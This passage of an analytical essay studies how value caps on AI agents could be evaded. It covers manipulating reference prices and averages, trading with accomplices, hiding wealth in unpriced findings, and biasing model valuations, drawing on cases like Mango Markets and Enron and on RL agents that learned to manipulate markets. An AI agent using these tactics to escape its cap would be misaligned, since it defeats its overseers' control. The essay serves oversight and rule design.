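For small sales, the slack grows in proportion to the number of units sold, while the loss grows with the square of that number. This is because the agent sells only a few units at a poor price, but the lower price applies to everything it still holds. The first dollars of slack therefore cost almost nothing, so without fees, some manipulation is worthwhile for any agent that can use the slack.

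Fees set a minimum cost for manipulation. In this pool, a small round trip costs about 0.003N/x dollars in fees for each dollar of slack, where N is the number of units in the pool and x is the agent's holding. A holder of 40 units pays 7.5 cents per dollar of slack, which would often be enough to make manipulation pointless. A holder of 4,000 units pays less than a tenth of a cent, so fees fail to deter large holders.

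*Dynamic Arbitrage from Price-Based Risk Constraints* (Nicolai and Risteska, 2025) proves that a market can pass the standard test for manipulation and still be open to it when some investors' permitted positions depend on recent prices. In a market with linear impact, the expected cost of a round trip u, written as a list of trades, is ½uᵀHu, where the matrix H records how each trade moves the prices of that trade and later ones. The market passes the test if this cost is never negative for trades that sum to zero, since no round trip is then expected to make money. But a trader can move the price so that the constrained investors have to buy or sell, and profit from their predictable orders. The corrected test adds those forced orders to H.

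They apply the test to funds that hold less of an asset when its measured volatility rises. Under their baseline assumptions, the market fails the test in 66.8% of simulated states when the funds' linked positions equal one day's trading volume. The danger is greatest in calm markets, where a small disturbance changes measured volatility the most.

Their attacker exploits other people's constraints, whereas a capped agent wants to loosen its own. But if many agents had value caps that forced them to sell when prices rose, an outsider might exploit them in the same way, by pushing a price up, selling short, and buying back from the capped agents as they sold to comply. The cap would then add to price swings, and careful agents would stay somewhat below it to avoid forced sales.

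### Mango Markets, where a high price loosened a limit

Most people who manipulate a valuation want it to be high. *Outsized Arbitrage* (Makarov, 2020) models a trader in an illiquid market who enlarges a position partly to prop up its value through price impact, which helps the trader survive periods of low valuation. Borrowers have a similar reason to inflate prices, because lenders will lend more against assets that are worth more.

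The best-known recent case involved Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency platform run by software. Users could borrow against the market value of their positions, with no other security. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* describes how, in October 2022, a trader called Avraham Eisenberg opened two accounts and took opposite positions in a contract tied to the price of the platform's token, MNGO, so that one account gained when the price rose and the other when it fell. He then bought large amounts of MNGO on three other platforms, which raised the price, and borrowed against the first account. When he sold the tokens the price fell, so he borrowed against the second account as well. He took more than $100 million in total, nearly everything on the platform.

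A higher price let Eisenberg borrow more, whereas under a value cap it would let an agent hold less of the asset. But both rules take the market price as given, even though a trader can move it on markets the rule-maker doesn't control.

The legal outcome is still uncertain. In 2024 a jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, in what the Justice Department called its first cryptocurrency open-market manipulation case. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian vacated the two commodities convictions and acquitted him of wire fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported that prosecutors would have to decide whether to retry him on the vacated charges.

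According to WilmerHale, the judge found that Eisenberg had manipulated the price, but prosecutors had failed to show that the commodities offences took place in New York. On wire fraud, he found that Eisenberg had made no false statement to the platform, because it had no rule against manipulation, did not formally require repayment, and measured the value of the collateral automatically.

DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* describes the government's brief, filed on 22 December 2025. Prosecutors argue that the word "borrow" implies an intention to repay, and that the platform's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. Searches up to December 2026 found no decision on the appeal. DL News' *Court dispatch* reports that defendants in another cryptocurrency case have cited the acquittal.

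An agent could lower a price before it is used to apply a cap without lying to anyone, so the cap's rules should state that moving the reference price to gain room under the cap is a breach. Enforcing this would still require evidence of the agent's purpose, and an agent usually has some ordinary reason to sell.

### Experiments with learning agents

An agent doesn't need instructions to manipulate a market if manipulation earns it a higher reward. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (2023), Megan Shearer, Gabriel Rauterberg and Michael Wellman simulated a trader with outside holdings whose value depended on a benchmark computed from market trades. They trained some of the trader's strategies with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The manipulator earned less from trading but considerably more from its outside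 holdings. A capped agent would face the same trade-off, except that its gain would be more room under the cap.

*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) tests whether a learning agent can find profitable round trips from limited data. The simulated market has one asset and 21 trading steps. The agent starts and ends with none of the asset, and can trade up to 15 units per step. If it trades v units, the price permanently moves by θ|v|^δ in the direction of the trade (θ is a coefficient of price impact, not the value of slack), and the agent also pays a temporary cost that grows with v. The paper sets δ to 0.1, so the permanent price change is far from proportional to trade size, and profitable round trips exist by construction.

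The learning agent receives only its holdings, the time step and the price as inputs. It uses DDPG, a method in which one neural network chooses the trades and another estimates the reward they will bring. After 500 practice episodes, it had learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything at the last one.

Its main competitor starts with the correct equations for the market, estimates their coefficients from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, and then computes the best round trip for the fitted model. Two other strategies use the true coefficients. One is restricted to a single buying speed and a single selling speed, and the other comes from a general numerical optimizer. The table gives each method's average profit in ten-thousandths of a unit of cash. Each test used 1,000 new simulations, and the whole procedure for the fitted models ran 100 times.

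| Method | High volatility (0.0168) | Intermediate (0.0030) | Low (0.0020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True coefficients, two speeds | 32 | 14 | 13 |
| True coefficients, optimizer | 48 | 25 | 23 |
| Model fitted to 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Model fitted to 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| Learning agent, 500 episodes | 11 | 5 | 5 |

At high volatility, random price changes obscured the effect, and no method made a statistically significant profit. At intermediate volatility, the learning agent made a small but significant profit (p = 0.01). The model fitted to 500 orders lost money, and the model fitted to 5,000 orders, ten times as much data as the learning agent had, roughly broke even. At low volatility, the learning agent again made a significant profit, but the model fitted to 5,000 orders earned more than twice as much. The paper's text attributes this higher profit to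 the model fitted to 500 orders, but its table shows that model losing money.

The learning agent did better with little data because it never had to estimate the coefficients. Estimates of δ were very noisy, and a strategy that is ideal for the wrong δ can be expensive.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to real markets. Nothing worked in the high-volatility setting, which is the realistic one because Tsaknaki and colleagues based it on Microsoft's share price in April 2018. Their printed reward formula also counts the price times the amount bought as an immediate gain, which favours buying whatever happens to the price later. Some of the apparent discovery may come from that formula. When they reversed the sign, the agent sold first and bought back at the end, which is the order that would suit a capped agent.

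*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) simulates a market with one large trader and 20,000 small ones who follow recent price movements. An evolutionary algorithm trained the large trader to maximise its final portfolio return over 2,000 days. The trader learned to buy, push up the price, sell and wait, and it repeated this cycle 8 to 11 times, for an average return of 37.7%. It could push the price up by placing buy and sell orders at the same time, but the cycles persisted when those orders had no effect on the price. The simulation assumes a rule for how trades move the price, so it shows that such a strategy can emerge in a market of that kind, but not that it would work on a real exchange.

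Learning agents can manipulate prices with words as well as trades. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) describes a trading agent that chose how many shares to trade and a mood from extremely negative to extremely positive. A small language model turned the mood into a social media post about the stock. Another simulated trader read a sample of posts, classified their tone and traded on it. The first agent was rewarded for the percentage change in its portfolio's value, and it learned to increase this by adjusting the tone of its posts. The simulated reader was built to be gullible, so the experiment is weak evidence of how far people would be taken in. But a capped agent could use gloomy posts in the same way to lower the market value of its own assets and stay under the cap.

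The agents in these experiments earned rewards for profit or portfolio value, not for staying under a cap. A capped agent's task is easier in that it doesn't have to make money on the round trip, but harder in that it has to lower the price at the right time and keep its larger holdings through later readings.

### Averaging over time

Reading the reference price at a known time gives traders a reason to trade heavily just before it, to move the price. The currency market has no closing price, so data vendors publish a "fix", a benchmark rate for a set time. WilmerHale describes a bank that took an order in December 2011 to sell a client about £2.25 billion at the 3 p.m. fix. The bank bought £1.2 billion in the last six minutes before the fix, when the pound reached its highest price of the day. The bank needed pounds to fill the order, so the buying alone doesn't show whether it meant to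 raise the price. A jury convicted the bank's head of currency trading of wire fraud, but an appeals court later overturned the conviction, partly because the Supreme Court had rejected the legal theory behind it.

A time-weighted average replaces the single reading with the mean of n readings at equal intervals:

A = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n

If the agent in the pool example pushes the price down to $250 for one hour out of 24, the 24-hour average falls only from $1,000 to about $969. To get the full effect, the agent has to hold the price at $250 all day. If other traders restore the price within an hour each time, it has to repeat its sale 24 times and buy the units back outside the pool at $1,000 each. This costs 24 × $500,000, or $12 million, to hide $2.75 million.

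If the averaging window lasts W hours and other traders take τ hours to restore the price, the agent has to push the price about W/τ times, so manipulation costs W/τ times the loss on one push. The protection therefore depends on other traders restoring the price quickly. In a thin market where nobody trades for a week, τ exceeds W, and the agent can hold the price at $250 through the whole day for the original $3,000.

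Averaging also leaves small manipulations cheap. Repeating the 10-unit sale from the earlier table 24 times costs about $2,400 and lowers the measured total by about $79,000, so each dollar of slack costs about three cents. An agent that values a dollar of slack at five cents would still profit from this.

The averaging window should cover the whole time between measurements. If the rule measures once a quarter but averages over only the last day, the agent has to hold the price down on only one day out of about ninety. Lengthening a continuously updated window works better against brief manipulation than against sustained manipulation. An agent that holds the price down all the time pays the same amount and gets the same slack each day, however long the window is.

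Nicolai and Risteska give another reason for using averages and delays. If a constraint responds at once to prices that the constrained traders are themselves moving, small price changes can force enormous trades. Using earlier prices prevents this feedback. They also cite Nicolai's result that no price-based rule that responds to risk can guarantee both immunity to manipulation and uninterrupted liquidity. If a cap uses delayed prices, the agent can't sell in the morning to gain room under the cap that afternoon, but it can still gain room by selling the day before.

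### Weighting by volume, and Duffie and Dworczak's benchmark

A volume-weighted average counts each trade in proportion to its size. If trade i is for qᵢ units at price pᵢ, and V is the total volume, then

P = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₘpₘ)/V

Suppose everyone else trades at the true price and the agent sells s units at an average of z dollars below it. The benchmark falls by sz/V. The agent has given up sz dollars on those sales, and its x units now count as x·sz/V dollars less. Each dollar of slack therefore costs it V/x dollars. Manipulation pays when θ > V/x, or equivalently when

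x > V/θ

This bound is useful because it depends only on the size of the holding, the volume in the window and the value of slack. Suppose slack is worth five cents per dollar each quarter. If the rule measures once a quarter using one day's trades, manipulation is profitable for any agent that holds more than 20 days' volume. If it uses the whole quarter's trades, the threshold rises to 20 quarters' volume, or five years of trading.

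Few holders of a widely traded share or commodity own that much. But in a district where 1% of the land changes hands each year, an agent with 10% of the land holds ten years' volume. The bound therefore weakens in thin markets, where the largest holders are also most likely to exceed it. An agent that expects to use its slack for longer also values it more.

In *Robust Benchmark Design*, Duffie and Dworczak (2021) study the general problem of how an administrator should compute a benchmark from the trades of people who may profit from distorting it. They show that if the administrator cannot detect or deter traders who split their orders, the best linear unbiased benchmark is the volume-weighted average price. A linear benchmark is a weighted sum of the trade prices, and an unbiased one is correct on average.

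Let w(s) be the weight of a trade of size s in the benchmark. Selling s units at z dollars below the true price costs sz and lowers the benchmark by w(s)z, so the agent looks for trades with the highest ratio of weight to size, w(s)/s. With 50 trades of equal weight, selling a single unit at $750 below the true price lowers the average by $15. An agent holding 4,000 units therefore gains $60,000 of slack under the cap at a cost of $750.

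Weighting trades in proportion to their size gives small trades less influence on the benchmark and leaves the agent nothing to gain by splitting or combining trades. If weight rose more slowly than size, the agent could split one large trade into many small ones and get more weight for the same number of units. If it rose faster, the agent could get more weight by combining trades. Proportional weights make the benchmark somewhat less accurate, however, because a few large trades can dominate it even if the small ones contain just as much information about value.

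The calculation assumes that the agent loses sz. If it sells to an accomplice, or to an account it secretly controls, the money stays within the group and the manipulation costs almost nothing. The agent can then report as much volume as it likes. Buying back at the low price also avoids the loss. In the pool example with no other traders, the sale and the repurchase both average $500, so the volume-weighted price is $500. The agent pays about $3,000 in fees, and its 4,000 units count as $2,000,000 instead of $4,000,000. An administrator who uses this benchmark therefore needs to know who is behind each trade and needs enough trades by other people.

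### Medians

The median is the middle value when prices are put in order, so a few extreme prices barely affect it. With 25 readings, an agent that controls 12 of them can push the median no lower than the lowest of the 13 honest readings. If the honest readings are all $1,000, the median stays at $1,000, however low the other 12 go. The agent has to control 13 readings to choose the median freely.

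A large manipulation of the median therefore costs as much as controlling a majority of the readings. If the readings come from different times, the agent has to hold the price down for more than half the window. If they come from different markets, it has to move the price in more than half of them and can choose the cheapest ones, so adding several small markets to a large one can make the median easier to manipulate. Eisenberg bought MNGO on three platforms, and manipulating a median of three requires control of only two.

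If the agent holds the price down for more than half the readings, the median is worse than the mean. With the price at $250 for 13 of the 25 readings, the mean falls to $610 but the median falls to $250. The median therefore suits markets where the main danger is a short attack. In a thin market, a patient agent needs to hold the price down for only slightly more than half the time to get the full effect. If the window contains only three trades, two low-priced trades with an accomplice are enough. A median weighted by volume requires the manipulator to account for half the volume instead, but trades with an accomplice can provide that too.

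### Random measurement times

The rule can also take its reading at a random moment that the agent can't predict. If it picks one of n moments with equal probability, and the agent holds the price down for k of them, the manipulation succeeds with probability k/n. The expected reading is

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n

which is the time-weighted average. On average, then, a random reading gives the agent the same slack as the average would, and at the same cost.

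A time-weighted average and a random reading differ in the risk they pose to the agent. Suppose the agent's resources fit under the cap only at the low price, and it holds the price down for 6 hours out of 24. With a time-weighted average, it knows beforehand how much slack this gives it. With a random reading, it has a 75% chance of exceeding the cap. If a breach carries a penalty F, the expected penalty is 0.75F, so a large enough F can deter the agent. But a severe penalty would also hurt an honest agent whose holdings rose in price just before the reading, unless the rule allowed time to correct a breach.

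Random readings also make it harder to meet the condition of computability in advance, because the agent cannot know before it buys which price will apply. One solution is to pick a random moment from each day after it ends and use the price at that moment for the next day's checks. The agent then knows the price before it buys, but could not have known which moment to manipulate. This does not help if the agent can hold the price down all day, since the reading will be low whichever moment is picked. In a thin market, holding the price down may cost the agent no more than the fees on one sale and one repurchase.

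## Resources that have no market price

Averages, medians and random readings of prices all require trades. Many resources trade too rarely for these methods to work, and some never trade. A value cap then fails the completeness condition, so its rules need another way to treat those resources.

### When a market price exists

Accountants and bank supervisors have both had to decide when a price is good enough to use. The IFRS Foundation's fair value standard, IFRS 13, relies on the idea of an active market, one with enough trading "to provide pricing information on an ongoing basis". It sorts the inputs to a valuation into three levels:

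- Level 1: quoted prices in active markets for identical assets. With few exceptions, a company must use these without adjustment.
- Level 2: other evidence that outsiders can observe, such as the price of a similar asset, or of an identical one in a market that is not active.
- Level 3: inputs that nobody can observe in a market, which may include the company's own data.

A valuation takes the level of its lowest-ranked significant input. A widely traded share is Level 1, an office building valued from the price per square metre of nearby sales is Level 2, and a business valued from its owner's profit forecast is usually Level 3.

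The fair value hierarchy in IFRS 13 ranks the evidence for a price, but it has no category for assets without one. If there is no market, the company must assume a sale on the measurement date and estimate what a buyer would pay. A cap that adopted IFRS 13 would therefore always produce a number, but for some resources that number could be based mostly on data from the agent.

Banking rules draw a sharper line. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for banks, governs which risk factors a bank may include in its own model of possible losses. A risk factor is a market price or rate that affects the value of the bank's positions. It must pass an eligibility test, which requires one of the following:

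- at least 24 real price observations in a year, with no 90-day period containing fewer than four
- at least 100 real price observations in the previous 12 months

Only one observation per day counts. The 100-observation option has no rule about gaps, so an asset that traded every working day for 20 weeks and then not at all for 32 weeks could still pass. Supervisors also consider data quality, and can exclude a factor even if it passes the count.

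A price counts as real if it comes from a verifiable arm's-length trade between other parties or from one of the bank's own transactions. The bank's own committed quotes (offers it is bound to honour) also count if an outside vendor, trading platform or exchange collects and verifies them. The bank being measured can therefore help create the evidence that a price exists. The trades must be orderly and not negligible in size, but under the guidance the benchmark for size is the bank's own usual transactions.

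A resource can also lose its price while the agent holds it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision allows for a crisis in which trading largely stops and many risk factors fail the test at once. A cap would also need a rule for this case, such as using the last good price for a fixed period.

### Why a price may be missing

Some resources have only an old price. Suppose a specialised cooling system sells twice a year, and the last one sold for $80,000 ten months ago. IFRS 13 lists signs of a thinly traded market, including few recent transactions, quotes that differ widely between dealers, and a large gap between buying and selling prices. More frequent trading would provide a current price.

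More trading does not make a unique asset, such as a plot of land beside a power station, easier to price, because no identical asset exists. A valuer has to use the prices of similar assets instead. If neighbouring plots sold for $50 to $90 per square metre, a plot of 10,000 square metres might be worth $500,000 to $900,000, or more if the power connection is valuable. IFRS 13 requires companies to pick the point in such a range that best represents fair value, which takes judgement.

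Other resources are useful to the agent but impossible to sell. An agent that has handled a company's purchasing for two years may have suppliers who give it credit and managers who approve its requests without checking them. It cannot transfer that trust to another agent. It might also have a non-transferable licence to access a hospital's records.

Accountants face the same difficulty with companies. The IFRS Foundation's *IAS 38 Intangible Assets* (2026) requires an intangible asset to be identifiable, meaning that the company could separate it from the business and sell or license it, or that it comes from legal rights. The company must also control the asset's benefits. The standard lists customer loyalty and market share among the things companies spend money on, but not all of these meet its definition. The benefits of a business that do not come from any separately identified asset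 are called goodwill. Goodwill gets a price only when someone buys the whole business, so an agent's goodwill would get a price only if someone bought the whole operation the agent runs.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, points out that a buyer cannot know what information is worth before having it, and after having it no longer needs to pay. Suppose an agent has an unreleased finding that halves the computing needed for some task. Buyers cannot judge the finding from a vague description, but if the agent explains the method, they can use it for free. The first buyer can also copy the information cheaply and undercut the seller. Patents and similar rights help only partly, because using information tends to reveal it.

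Arrow suggests that buyers might rely on the average value of information of the same kind. Suppose nine in ten findings of some kind are worthless and the tenth is worth $1,000,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart would pay at most $100,000 for one. An agent that knows from testing that its finding works would then hold something worth ten times its market price. Private data is somewhat easier to sell because the seller can show a sample, but a buyer may not be able to tell from the sample how useful the rest would be to them.

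A cap based on market value is hard to apply to resources that have no market, such as an agent's findings, data and reputation, but the agent can use them without selling them.

### Why theory may give a range

Arrow also describes an ideal economy in which people can trade every good separately for every circumstance, such as wheat to be delivered only if the rainfall is good. In that economy, a resource with uncertain benefits would still have a definite price, the sum of the prices of what it delivers in each circumstance. Real economies lack most of these markets, partly because insurers often cannot tell bad luck from the insured's own choices, so generous fire insurance encourages carelessness or arson.

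The agent-independence condition depends on the same distinction between circumstances s and the agent's record a. Other people will be reluctant to bet on outcomes the agent controls, so markets are especially likely to be missing for the agent's own projects.

When a resource has no market price, finance theorists look for limits on what its price could be. They assume that there is no arbitrage, meaning no set of trades that costs nothing, cannot lose money and might make some. Under this assumption, a mix of traded assets that gives exactly the same payoffs as the resource must have the same price as the resource. A market is complete if traded assets can reproduce every payoff, and incomplete otherwise. *Geometry of polar wedges and super-replication prices in incomplete financial markets* attributes incompleteness to features such as price jumps, transaction costs and illiquidity.

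Lorig (2026), in *An Introduction to Financial Derivatives*, gives an example with three outcomes. A share costs $100 today and will be worth $130, $100 or $70 at the end of the period, and the interest rate is zero. The unpriced resource is the right to buy one share for $100 at the end. It can be compared with half a share bought partly with a $35 loan:

| Final share price | Payoff of the right | Half a share minus the $35 debt |
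|---|---|---|
| $130 | $30 | $30 |
| $100 | $0 | $15 |
| $70 | $0 | $0 |

The half share costs $50, of which $35 is borrowed, so the mix costs $15. If $130 and $70 were the only possible outcomes, the mix would match the right, and the right would have to cost $15. Because the middle outcome is also possible, no mix of shares and borrowing matches the right. The right must still cost less than $15. Otherwise a trader could sell it, buy the mix, and have a chance of gaining $15 with no risk of loss. It must also cost more than zero, because its owner might receive money and will never owe any. Any price between zero and $15 leaves no opportunity for arbitrage.

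The same result follows from giving each outcome a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1 and reproducing the price of the share:

130q₁ + 100q₂ + 70q₃ = 100

This requires q₁ = q₃. Call this common weight q, so the middle weight is 1 − 2q and q lies between 0 and ½. The right pays $30 in the first outcome only, so its price is 30q, which lies between $0 and $15. Arca (2025) shows in *Market viability and completeness for multinomial models* that in any market with finitely many outcomes, all the consistent weightings are mixtures of a few extreme ones, and gives an algorithm to find those extremes. An overseer could therefore compute the price bounds before the agent acts, if someone could list the outcomes and payoffs.

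One more price can remove the uncertainty. If the right trades at $10, then q is ⅓, which determines the price of everything else that depends on the share. In Lorig's example, a right to sell the share for $90, which pays $20 in the worst outcome, must cost $6.67. The second price is therefore only as reliable as the first. An agent that could push the price of the first right down to $3 would reduce q to 0.1 and the value of the second right to $2, without trading the second right.

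Economic assumptions can narrow the range too. In *Beyond Arbitrage*, John Cochrane and Jesús Saá-Requejo also rule out "good deals", investments with a very high expected gain for their risk. If the three outcomes are equally likely and no investment has an expected gain of more than half its standard deviation, the price of the right must be between about $6.46 and $13.54. But these bounds depend on the probabilities, and the agent may be the best-informed source of probabilities about its own research.

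For an unreleased finding, the range of arbitrage-free prices could be too wide to be useful. Suppose the finding will be worth $1,000,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, and no traded asset's value depends on whether it works. If the interest rate is zero, any price between $0 and $1,000,000 is then free of arbitrage. Lorig sets a similar exercise about a contract whose payoff depends on the temperature, which nobody can trade.

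### What a cap could do with unpriced resources

A cap could leave unpriced resources out, count them at cost, count them at an upper bound, or forbid them. Suppose an agent with a $1,000,000 cap has $600,000 in cash and chips, plus three resources without a market price:

| | Cost to the agent | Highest plausible value |
|---|---|---|
| Private dataset | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Unreleased finding | $50,000 | $2,000,000 |
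| Goodwill of customers | $0 | $500,000 |

If the rule leaves out the three resources, the agent is $400,000 under the cap. If the rule counts them at cost, the agent's total is $750,000, which is $250,000 under the cap. If the rule counts them at their upper bounds, the total is $3,500,000, which is $2,500,000 over the cap. If the rule bans them, the agent is in breach whatever they are worth.

In accounting, a company does not record goodwill it has built up itself as an asset. If a cap similarly left out resources that have no market price, an agent could hide wealth in them. Suppose an agent has filled its $1,000,000 cap with cash. It spends $900,000 on research and obtains findings worth $900,000. Its measured total falls to $100,000, so it can refill the cap from new income. After five rounds, it has $1,000,000 in cash and $4,500,000 in findings, and its measured total has never exceeded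 the cap.

Arrow's problem would make the findings hard to sell for their full value. But the agent could license some of them one at a time, spending each payment before the next arrived. It could also use the findings itself. If one finding halves the computing the agent needs, $1,000,000 of computing can do work that used to require $2,000,000. Even an agent with no wish to evade the cap would have a reason to prefer research to other investments.

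Counting these resources at cost would, in the same example, use up $900,000 of the cap for the first $900,000 spent on findings, leaving no room for new cash. This rule is also easy to apply in advance if the agent's spending records are reliable. However, it would have to differ from ordinary accounting. According to the accountancy body ICAEW, companies record qualifying intangible assets at cost, but immediately charge against profit most of what they spend creating their own. A cap that copied this treatment would leave out most of the agent's own research.

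Cost can also be a poor guide to value. Arrow notes that businesses learn about demand and production as a by-product of their ordinary work. An agent that collected a dataset while serving customers might count it at zero, while another that bought the same dataset would count it at $100,000. The two agents would have the same holdings but different measured values, which violates agent-independence. Counting the money spent on failed research penalizes an agent for an unlucky experiment, but if the agent can write that money off, it gains by reporting that a successful experiment failed.

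**Counting them at an upper bound.** If the bounds are right, this rule never lets the true total exceed the cap. Let P be the set of all price lists that are consistent with the evidence. The rule then requires that

p·x ≤ B for every p in P

The permitted holdings are those that meet the cap under every price list, so the permitted set stays convex. The bound should be on the total value, because adding up a separate bound for each resource can overstate it. In the share example, a contract that pays $30 if the price rises is worth at most $15, and one that pays $30 if the price stays at $100 is worth at most $30. Only one of them can pay, so together they are worth at most $30, although their separate bounds add up to $45.

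The rule can block harmless work. Suppose an agent wants to run ten independent medical research projects, each with a 5% chance of a finding worth $1,000,000 and otherwise worth nothing. Their expected total value is $500,000, and the chance that two or more succeed and take the total above $1,000,000 is only about 9%. But all ten could succeed, so the upper bound is $10,000,000. A $1,000,000 cap would allow only one project, and only if the agent held nothing else. Goodwill, or a finding with many possible uses, may have no credible upper bound, in which case the rule amounts to a ban.

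Forbidding the agent to acquire unpriced resources avoids the need to value them. A ban suits resources that the agent has to take a distinct step to acquire, such as an exclusive licence or a purchased customer list. It is much harder to apply to knowledge and trust, which an agent gains by doing its job well. The rule could instead require the agent to give up exclusive control, for instance by publishing its findings, handing its data to its principal and dealing with customers in the principal's name. Publishing a finding would remove most of its resale value, but the agent could still use it. Some findings, such as a flaw in widely used software, may also be dangerous to publish.

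The choice of rule also affects whether the agent wants a resource to pass the price test. Suppose a cap uses Basel's threshold of 24 observations a year and leaves out whatever fails. If a type of chip trades on 25 days a year, and the agent makes the only trade on two of those days, it can stop trading, reduce the count to 23, and so remove its entire stock of those chips from the total.

If resources without a market price are counted at an upper bound on their value, the agent would benefit from establishing a lower market price. Suppose it holds 1,000 rarely traded chips that are worth $500 each, which is also their upper bound. It sells one chip for $100 twice a month. After 24 sales, the number of trades alone would be enough to establish a market price of $100, and the agent's measured total, including the cash from the sales, would fall from $500,000 to $100,000. The agent would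 have lost $9,600 to gain $400,000 of room under the cap, or 2.4 cents per dollar, and it would lose less if it sold to an accomplice. If the overseer refused to count trades by the agent and its associates, too few trades might remain to establish a price.

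## Values computed by a model, and how holders bend them

When a resource has no dependable market price, a cap can still count it using a value estimated from other information, which is called mark-to-model valuation. The estimate depends on forecasts and assumptions that the holder often supplies, and a capped agent has a reason to supply ones that give a low figure.

### How a model values an asset

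The IFRS Foundation's fair value standard lists three common approaches to valuation. The income approach converts forecast cash flows into a value today, the market approach uses the prices of comparable assets, and the cost approach estimates what a replacement would cost.

Suppose an agent owns a small data centre that rents computing to local businesses. Under the income approach, a valuer forecasts the cash it will bring in each year after costs, C₁, C₂ and so on. Money that arrives later is worth less today, so the valuer divides each year's cash by a growing power of 1 + r. Here r is the discount rate, the yearly return that buyers would demand from an investment with this much risk. The value is the total:

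V = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

If the cash grows forever at a steady rate g that is lower than r, this simplifies to

V = C₁/(r − g)

Say the valuer expects revenue of $500,000 next year, costs of $400,000, growth of 3% and a discount rate of 8%. The data centre is then worth $100,000/0.05, or $2,000,000. Here is what happens if the valuer changes the assumptions one after another, keeping each earlier change:

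| Assumption | Cash next year | r − g | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | $100,000 | 5% | $2,000,000 |
| Discount rate of 9% instead of 8% | $100,000 | 6% | $1,666,667 |
| Growth of 2% instead of 3% | $100,000 | 7% | $1,428,571 |
| Revenue 6% lower | $70,000 | 7% | $1,000,000 |

An outsider would find it hard to call any one of these changes unreasonable, but together they halve the value. The value is so sensitive because it depends on small differences between larger numbers. Costs take up most of the revenue, so a 6% cut in revenue removes 30% of the cash.

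Valuing an asset by comparable sales also leaves room for judgement. Suppose the agent's data centre generates $100,000 in cash a year, and three similar ones sold for 10, 15 and 20 times their yearly cash. The agent's is then worth between $1,000,000 and $2,000,000, depending on which of the three it most resembles. The agent could argue for the lowest figure by truthfully pointing out that its building is old and its customers might leave.

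The IFRS Foundation's standard restricts some of these choices. A company must use the assumptions that other buyers and sellers would make, and must value an asset at its best use, even if the company plans to use it differently. An agent that bought a patent only to stop others from using it would have to value the patent as if a buyer would exploit it. But the standard presumes that the current use is the best one unless there is evidence to the contrary, so an agent might put a valuable site to a low-value use and rely on the presumption to report a lower value.

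The standard also lets a legal restriction on an asset lower its value if buyers would take it into account. An agent could therefore reduce the measured value of its data centre by accepting a binding limit on expansion that it never planned to exceed.

Companies must apply their valuation methods consistently, but they can switch if the new method represents fair value at least as well, for example after new information appears or market conditions change. An agent could constantly look for reasons to switch and cite only those that lower the total value of its resources.

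### The purchase price as a starting point

Paragraph 64 of the standard requires a company to calibrate its model so that it gives the purchase price on the first day, if that price is fair value at the time of purchase and later valuations will use inputs that nobody can observe. This stops a company from buying an asset for $1,000,000 and immediately declaring it worth $2,000,000.

If a capped agent buys an asset for less than it is worth, calibrating the model to the purchase price can keep the asset undervalued. Suppose the agent buys the data centre for $1,200,000 from a seller who needs cash quickly, and the valuer accepts that price as fair. With forecast cash of $100,000 and growth of 3%, the model matches the price only if the discount rate is about 11.3%. If the forecast for the next year's cash later rises to $150,000, the calibrated model values the data centre at $1,800,000,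 still 60% of the $3,000,000 it would be worth at a discount rate of 8%.

As safeguards, the standard requires a company to ask whether the purchase price was fair value, and requires later valuations to reflect observable data such as the prices of similar assets. An overseer would have to apply both checks strictly, because otherwise the agent could buy from an accomplice and set the starting point as low as it liked.

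### Enron and Infinity Q

The American energy company Enron shows how easily a holder can control a model. It owned stakes in businesses that were not publicly traded, valued them with its own models, and overstated its assets. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Complaint* against Raymond Bowen, a former Enron executive, Enron needed another $100 million of earnings to meet its targets for the last quarter of 2000. Senior managers ordered an increase of about that amount in the recorded value of Mariner Energy, an oil and gas company. After Enron went bankrupt, a detailed review concluded that Mariner's value should fall by about $257 million.

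The investment adviser Infinity Q told investors that an independent pricing service valued some of its funds' holdings. The SEC's *Complaint* (2022) alleges that Infinity Q's founder, James Velissaris, altered the computer code in the service's models, entered false inputs, chose models that could not value the positions properly, and cherry-picked a key input. By September 2020 the funds were overvalued by more than $1 billion. Some valuations were mathematically impossible, and the same position sometimes had different values in two funds.

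Velissaris also earned fees that rose with the reported values. An agent under a cap could use the same methods to understate the value of its assets. Low valuations might attract less suspicion, because investors lose money when they buy at inflated values, while nobody has to buy an asset because its owner undervalues it.

### Banks that understated their risk

Banks sometimes want a model to give a low value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that their trading positions should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Regulators set the capital a bank needs for its trading at a multiple of the VaR it reports, so a bank that reports a lower VaR can operate with less capital.

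Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether banks under-report their value-at-risk (VaR). Using 497 quarterly observations from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013, they counted "exceptions", the days on which a bank lost more than its reported VaR. An accurate model should produce exceptions on 1% of trading days, or 0.63 per quarter of about 63 trading days. The banks averaged 0.54 per quarter over the whole period, but 0.09 in 2002–2006 and 1.52 in 2007–2009.

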